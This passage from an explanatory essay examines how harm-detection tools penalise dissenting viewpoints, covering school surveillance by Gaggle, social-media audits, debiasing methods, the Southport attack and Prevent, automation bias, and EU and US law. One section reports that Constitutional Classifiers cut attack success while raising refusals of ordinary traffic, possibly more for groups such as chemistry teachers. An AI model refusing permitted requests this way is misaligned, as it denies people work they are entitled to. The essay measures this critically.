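Both the live audit and the outcome test depend on labels from outside the system. In an extreme form of label bias, an auditor counts every removed post as harmful, so every removal is correct by definition and the false positive rate is zero for all groups.

Twitter's removals would have been poor labels of harm even without political bias. Tonneau and colleagues found that only 20.4% of hateful tweets had disappeared after five months, so an auditor who relied on removals would have counted the other four-fifths as harmless. Other tweets disappeared almost as often, partly because Twitter removed scams and adult content, so hateful tweets probably made up less than 1% of all the tweets that disappeared.

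Arrests have the same problem. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes the case of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. In August 2023 she joked in a school chat about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle, a program that scans students' school accounts, picked up the message. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the program as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". An auditor who treated arrests as proof of danger would count this alert as a success.

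In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. The hospitalizations are also weak labels, because the authorities hospitalized many of the children to find out whether they were in danger.

Lawrence, Kansas, provides better evidence, because school officials there recorded their judgment of each alert. According to data the Associated Press obtained through a records request, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months, and officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 false alarms about homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The principal's office also summoned photography students over suspected nudity in their pictures, but the students' own copies showed the alarm was false.

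Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before it alerts a school, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. If they did so in Lawrence, the nonissues were false positives that the staff missed.

The company has defended the program mainly by citing the harm it can prevent. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who supported children's right to express themselves but added that "in order to do so, they must be alive". District officials said the program had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Detecting those threats could justify many false alarms, but it doesn't show how many were necessary.

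In *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, Budington asked the district for any audits of Gaggle's accuracy or bias, and the district had none. In September 2024, Gaggle told the district that it couldn't answer fully without disclosing intellectual property. It instead cited a survey in which 95% of its users said the program helped keep students safe from threats. The school employees who answered would know about the alerts that helped, but seldom about the students the program missed.

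The Lawrence counts give a precision of a little over a third, but no false positive rate, because nobody reported how many harmless documents Gaggle scanned. They also aren't split by viewpoint. A student journalist who writes about guns and suicide will set off more alerts than a classmate who writes about sport, even if criticizing the school has no effect on the program's alerts. To find out whether criticism has an effect, an auditor would have to relabel a random sample of both students' documents, including those that Gaggle didn't flag.

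That may no longer be possible in Lawrence. The school district let its Gaggle contract end in 2025 (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*) and switched to a similar product from ManagedMethods. Nine current and former students are suing over the surveillance, with a trial scheduled for January 2027. When student journalists asked for records of the switch, the district took months to respond, and a judge ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

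### Who can get the data?

Outside researchers have lost much of the data access that made large audits possible. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act is supposed to restore some of researchers' access to data by requiring platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month to provide it. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026, as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The law doesn't cover an employer's insider-threat software or a police database.

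Article 40 of the law sets separate procedures for access to public and non-public data. Public data can include posts and view counts, but auditing live decisions also requires data on what the platform flagged, which is usually non-public. To get it, researchers must work at an academic institution, study a risk to society as a whole, meet strict security standards, and show that they can't obtain the data elsewhere. A national regulator, usually Ireland's, decides whether to grant access. As of mid-September 2026, regulators had approved no requests for non-public data, according to a conference talk summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

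Public data can be studied without a regulator's permission, but it is easy to misread. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested the widespread belief that TikTok secretly limits the reach of some political views. For most of April 2026, they recorded hourly the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 real accounts, collecting 556,946 observations.

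When the researchers compared all the hourly counts on Israel and Palestine, pro-Palestinian videos seemed to have less reach relative to their accounts' follower numbers (p < $10^{-140}$). But each hourly count is nearly the same as the one before it, and only 25 accounts covered this topic. When they used one figure per account, the difference disappeared (p = 0.81). They also shuffled the political labels at random, so that no real effect could remain. The hourly method still found a significant difference 95% of the time, while the account method did so about 4% of the time.

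The median pro-Palestinian account also had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, and the pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. With so few accounts, the study can rule out only a moderate or large penalty, so TikTok might still have reduced one side's reach slightly.

Automated test accounts give an auditor more control, because the auditor decides how they behave. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes 1,120 accounts that language models ran on X for 24 days in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 fictional personas, and the model running it chose what to like and whom to follow. The researchers randomly changed the age, gender or location that X could see while keeping the persona the same, so they could attribute a systematic difference in the feeds to that detail.

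A study of X found that its algorithmic feed showed more toxic and more right-leaning content than its chronological one, and reduced left-leaning content for right-leaning users. But the study didn't randomize politics separately from behavior. A conservative persona liked different posts from a progressive one, so the difference between their feeds combines X's response to their views with its response to their behavior.

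The accounts also never wrote posts, which spared other users but means the study can't show whose posts X would flag. To test that, the accounts would have to publish matched texts, preferably where nobody else could see them, as Shukla and colleagues did on private Twitch streams.

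## What reduces the penalty, and what does it cost?

Once an audit finds a viewpoint penalty, the operator can correct the labels, replace features, change the training, or handle the scores differently. All of these can reduce false alarms, but most also let some harm through.

### Correcting the labels

In the earlier example of an employer with 100,000 staff, biased labels made distrustful employees look 3.7 times as likely as trusting ones to do harm, when the true ratio was 1. All the mistakes were among the roughly 460 people labeled harmful. Suppose new raters reread those 460 files and correct 90% of the mistakes. About 40 of the 20,000 distrustful employees and 96 of the 80,000 trusting ones would still be labeled harmful, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. Because harm is rare, the raters have few files to reread. But if they also wrongly clear a tenth of the real cases, the tool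 loses 10 of its 100 true examples of harm.

Correcting bad labels seems to work better than trying to offset them during training. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several debiasing methods on toxicity classifiers and found them limited. Correcting the labels reduced the link between African American English and toxicity more, even though a language model helped produce the corrections.

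An operator can also recruit raters with differing politics and count a text as harmful only if most raters on each side agree. This protects a dissenter whose post offends only one side, but misses harm that only one side recognizes. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that more conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so this rule would probably let some racist posts through. The operator could use the rule for political opinions and a different one for slurs and threats.

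### Replacing belief with conduct

An operator can replace a feature such as "hostile to the police" with specific acts, such as threatening someone, naming a target, acquiring a weapon or copying files without permission. About 49 of the electricity company's 98 false alarms were due to criticism of the police. If one of the tool's 16 correct flags also depended on that criticism, then without the feature it would catch 15 harmful employees and raise 49 false alarms. Its precision would rise from 14% to 23%.

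The company would then have to repeat its audit, because other features may carry the same information. It would also have less time to act. An employee may not copy the files until the night of the theft, whereas in one study cited earlier, signs of disgruntlement appeared up to 48 months before an insider attack. Conduct can also mislead, since a whistleblower may copy files for a good reason.

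### Changing the training

Adding harmless examples of dissent weakens a misleading link between a word and the harmful label. In the earlier toxicity example, the word "gay" was 13.5 times as frequent in toxic comments as in others. Adding 500 harmless comments that contain the word would lower the ratio to about 1.06.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues added harmless text from Wikipedia to a classifier's training data. On their test sentences, the differences in false positive rates between identity terms fell by about 29% in total. The differences in missed toxicity fell by about 16%, and the classifier remained just as good at ranking toxic sentences above harmless ones. A remedy that lets through almost no additional harm is worth trying early, but someone has to find harmless examples that resemble what real dissenters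 write, since encyclopedia articles don't sound much like an angry post about the police.

Reweighting keeps the same examples but changes how much each one counts. The developer multiplies every example from group $g$ with label $y$ by

$w = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$

so that group and label become unrelated in the weighted data. For the employer with 460 harmful labels, each distrustful person labeled harmful would count as 0.42 of a person and each trusting one as 1.53. This removes the false ratio of 3.7 without anyone rereading a file. It would also have removed a real difference, so it makes sense only if the developer has reason to think that the groups behave alike.

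In adversarial removal, one part of the model learns to predict harm while another, the adversary, learns to predict the writer's viewpoint from the model's internal numbers. Training also adjusts the model to make the adversary's predictions fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) found that a newly trained classifier could still recover much of the hidden information after the adversary's accuracy had dropped to chance. The adversary's failure therefore doesn't prove that the penalty is gone.

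The best measurements for language-model classifiers come from a different field, the filtering of questions about chemical and biological weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic listed forbidden and permitted topics and had a model generate training examples of both. The classifier learns from the permitted examples, for instance, that a recipe for mustard is harmless although one for mustard gas is not. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A successor in Cunningham and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

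These results make it hard to argue that a sensitive classifier must raise many false alarms. But they are averages over all users, most of whom never mention chemistry, so the false positive rate for chemistry teachers could be much higher. An operator who copies the method to detect extremism should write examples of permitted dissent and measure the rate among dissenters separately.

### Higher thresholds and second signs

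Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for everyone, but it can widen the relative gap between harmless dissenters and other harmless people. Suppose that harmless people's scores follow a bell curve and that dissent adds half a standard deviation. If the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for non-dissenters, the tool flags 15.9% of harmless dissenters and 6.7% of other harmless people, a ratio of 2.4. Raising the threshold by another standard deviation cuts the rates to 2.3% and 0.6% but increases the ratio to 3.7.

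A classifier with a higher threshold misses more harm. In the earlier example of police referrals, the AI company reported nine future attackers at the lower threshold but only five at the higher one.

An operator can instead require a second sign of danger before acting. If two independent checks each catch 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, requiring both would wrongly flag only 1% but catch 64%. Critics of the police don't get this benefit if both checks react to their opinion. Two classifiers trained on the same labels will often misjudge the same person in the same way, so the second sign should be a different kind of evidence, preferably the person's conduct.

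### Would a conduct-based rule have caught the Southport attacker?

Some attackers reveal a fascination with violence years before they attack, and a tool that ignores belief and fixation may miss them. In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls and wounded ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport, in northern England. His schools had referred him to Prevent three times when he was 13 and 14. Each time, counter-terrorism police closed the case without sending it to a Channel panel.

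The table draws on the Home Office's *Prevent Learning Review* and the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026).

| Referral | Reading and remarks | New conduct known to police | Why police closed the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Searches about US school shootings; a request for a picture of a severed head | Carried a knife to school about 10 times; attacked a pupil with a hockey stick while carrying a knife | No terrorism concern; other agencies were involved |
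| February 2021 | Posts about the Libyan dictator Gaddafi | None | The posts showed no extremist ideology |
| April 2021 | Web pages about an attack at London Bridge; talk of the IRA, MI5 and Israel | None | An interest in current affairs, without extreme views |

The absence of a clear ideology counted in his favor. According to the Home Office review, ideology was the central theme in the handling of all three referrals. Two officers visited him at home in January 2020, heard no extremist views, and noted that his violence was aimed at pupils who he said had bullied him. Yet a letter to Prevent staff six months earlier had said that an obsession with massacres could qualify even if someone's ideology was unclear. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), an official review for the Home Secretary, reports that a joint team of police and MI5 officers had preferred to send the case toward Channel,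 but the case officer and supervisor decided otherwise.

Adrian Fulford, the retired judge leading the inquiry, considered uncertainty over ideology a significant factor but called the rejection of the first referral "simply the wrong decision", according to Newswav's *Southport killer’s parents ‘bear considerable blame’ for ‘preventable’ attack, damning report finds*.

A conduct-based rule would almost certainly have kept that first case open. By December 17, 2019, police knew that the boy had planned an assault and had told an officer he meant to finish off his victim with the knife. One of his relatives had also told them about a "hit list" of three people, though this was unconfirmed. Under a rule based on weapons, targets and attempted attacks, these were several reasons to continue, even without considering his web searches. Southport is therefore strong evidence against requiring an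 ideology, but not against requiring conduct.

His remarks were much harder to interpret. Prevent's assessment recorded that he had called the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing a good thing. According to the Southport Inquiry, he had called it "a good battle" in a religious education lesson and, when the teacher asked, said he was giving the attacker's point of view. The remark seems sinister in hindsight, but another pupil could say the same thing when discussing what terrorists believe.

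The later referrals show a weakness in conduct-based rules. Posts about Gaddafi and web pages about London Bridge would not have triggered such a rule on their own, so the police would have closed both cases again. The rule works only if each assessment takes the person's earlier conduct into account. The boy had pleaded guilty to assault and weapons offenses in February 2020, yet both 2021 assessments recorded that capability and intent were "non evident". Police had also misspelled his surname, and the supervisor on the second referral couldn't find the first.

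The warning missed in March 2022 was also conduct. Police found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and mentioned making poison, and they took him home. The inquiry concluded that officers who understood his history would have arrested him and probably searched the house, where they would have found the seeds he had bought to make ricin.

The police never obtained his school's record of one day's browsing, which contained repeated searches for pictures of gruesome injuries and contradicted what he had told them about his internet use. It could still have helped them check the story of someone who had already attacked a pupil, which is very different from using browsing records to pick a child out of a school.

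The inquiry similarly suggests that any further power to monitor or restrict a child's internet use should focus on children who have both committed significant violence and shown signs of a fascination with it. Elsewhere it treats it as self-evident that online behavior is an effective predictor of offline behavior, which goes further than the weak correlations in the research on extremist material.

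A second case in Anderson's review is less favorable to conduct-based rules. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the member of parliament David Amess in 2021, came to Prevent's attention through his school in 2014. A Channel panel adopted his case, which might never have been opened under a rule that required a weapon or a target. But finding him early did not prevent the murder. Only one of the seven mentoring sessions that police commissioned took place, and he hid his beliefs during it. Anderson doubts that anyone can be sure the full program would have stopped him.

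So ignoring belief may miss some attackers, but nobody can calculate how many from two cases that officials reviewed because they ended in murder. To know how many false alarms the conduct-based rule would raise, we would also need to know how many other boys took knives to school, hurt a classmate and never killed anyone. There are surely many more of them than attackers, though a referral is easier to justify after an assault than after a web search.

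The government has since made ideology less important. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) confirms that a referral doesn't need a clear ideology, and that staff can't close a repeat referral without approval from a senior police officer. In nine areas, officials tracked about 50 people for a year after they had left Prevent but might still be violent, to make sure another service took them on. The same document reports more than 66,000 referrals since 2015, about 12,850 of which reached a panel. Dropping the ideology requirement without requiring evidence of any conduct could add many harmless teenagers with morbid interests to the referrals.

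A change to the criminal law is closer to a rule based on conduct. In April 2026 the Home Secretary told Parliament that planning an attack was not a crime unless the planner had an ideology (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In its *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), the Home Office promises to make planning any mass casualty attack a crime. The police could then act on the plan without deciding what the planner believes.

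### Do human reviewers correct the score?

The Southport officers may have trusted an earlier rating too much. A police intelligence unit had rated the first referral as having no relevance to terrorism. The unit used such ratings to help decide whether to store information in a police database, but the Home Office review suggests that the Prevent officer may have taken this one to mean that the boy posed no terrorist risk. The reviewers could not interview the officers, so this remains a plausible guess. Middle East Eye complains that the later inquiry did not look closely enough at how Prevent referrals were managed.

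Experiments with computer advice have found the same tendency, which researchers call automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2012) reviewed studies of decision-support systems, many of them in health care, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

People don't always defer, though. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow those. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that staff in the same county reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children they investigated from 20% under the algorithm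 alone to 9%. These workers had information that the algorithm lacked, including what the caller had said. A moderator who sees only a post and its score has much less information.

Reviewers who share the classifier's bias can improve its precision while making its treatment of dissenters worse. The table shows how this could happen at the electricity company, assuming reviewers wrongly dismiss two of the 16 real cases.

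| | Correct flags left | Harmless critics left | Other harmless people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 16 | 56 | 42 | 14% |
| Fair reviewers, who dismiss 80% of all false alarms | 14 | about 11 | about 8 | 42% |
| Biased reviewers, who dismiss 80% of other false alarms but 20% of those about critics | 14 | about 45 | about 8 | 21% |

The company could truthfully report that the biased reviewers had raised precision from 14% to 21%. But critics would make up 84% of the false alarms, up from 57%. If the company also used the reviewers' decisions as new labels, the next version of the tool would learn their bias.

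A company can make reviewers less likely to defer to a classifier's score by having them record their own judgment before they see it. It can also mix unflagged cases into their work so that they can't assume every case is suspicious. Both measures take staff time, but reviewing the unflagged cases also shows how much harm the tool misses.

Appeals bring in information that neither the classifier nor the first reviewer had, such as the novelist's manuscript or the accountant's letter to the regulator. They are useful only if the person knows about the flag and the reason for it. A platform can usually explain why it removed a post without much risk, but an employer that tells a suspected thief about an investigation may lose the evidence. The employer could instead tell the employee after the investigation ends, or ask someone outside the security team to argue the employee's side.

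### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", which is close to a conduct-based rule. But the word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a tool that combines someone's opinions with one relevant fact about their conduct may fall outside the ban.

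Many such tools will count as high-risk instead, including police software that helps predict offending and software that monitors employees' behavior. Their developers must check the training data for bias and design the tools so that people can oversee them, taking automation bias into account. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The ban doesn't cover an employer that predicts policy breaches rather than crimes, and ordinary content moderation isn't on the high-risk list. The act also exempts systems used only for national security.

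The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't necessarily avoid this restriction by having an employee approve the result. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions or philosophical beliefs. One exception covers opinions that people have clearly made public themselves, so a public post has less protection than a private email.

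The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to give users reasons for removing a post and to let them complain. Platforms can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. They can still prohibit lawful opinions in their terms of service, as long as they apply the terms with regard for users' fundamental rights.

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), officials can't punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. The government can defend surveillance more easily than punishment. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's surveillance of political activity because the plaintiffs had shown no specific harm beyond feeling inhibited.

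The Privacy Act of 1974 more specifically bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a law or the person concerned authorizes the record, or it is relevant to an authorized law enforcement activity. That last exception is broad, but in *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a federal appeals court ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the website Antiwar.com because the FBI had not justified keeping it.

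Federal rules for criminal-intelligence databases come closest to requiring evidence of conduct before considering a person's views. Police databases that operate with certain federal grants can't hold information about a person's political, religious or social views unless it relates directly to criminal conduct and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in it. A comment about a demonstration wouldn't be grounds for entering the critic of the police into such a database. If the critic had threatened an officer, the comment could go in as evidence of motive.

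These three American limits generally don't apply to private companies. A platform can remove political speech that the government couldn't punish, and the First Amendment protects many of its moderation choices. Most private employers can also score their employees' opinions, although some states restrict what they can do with the scores. California, for example, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. Federal labor law protects most private-sector employees who complain together about pay or working conditions, even if they have no union, but it doesn't protect an employee who complains alone about the police.
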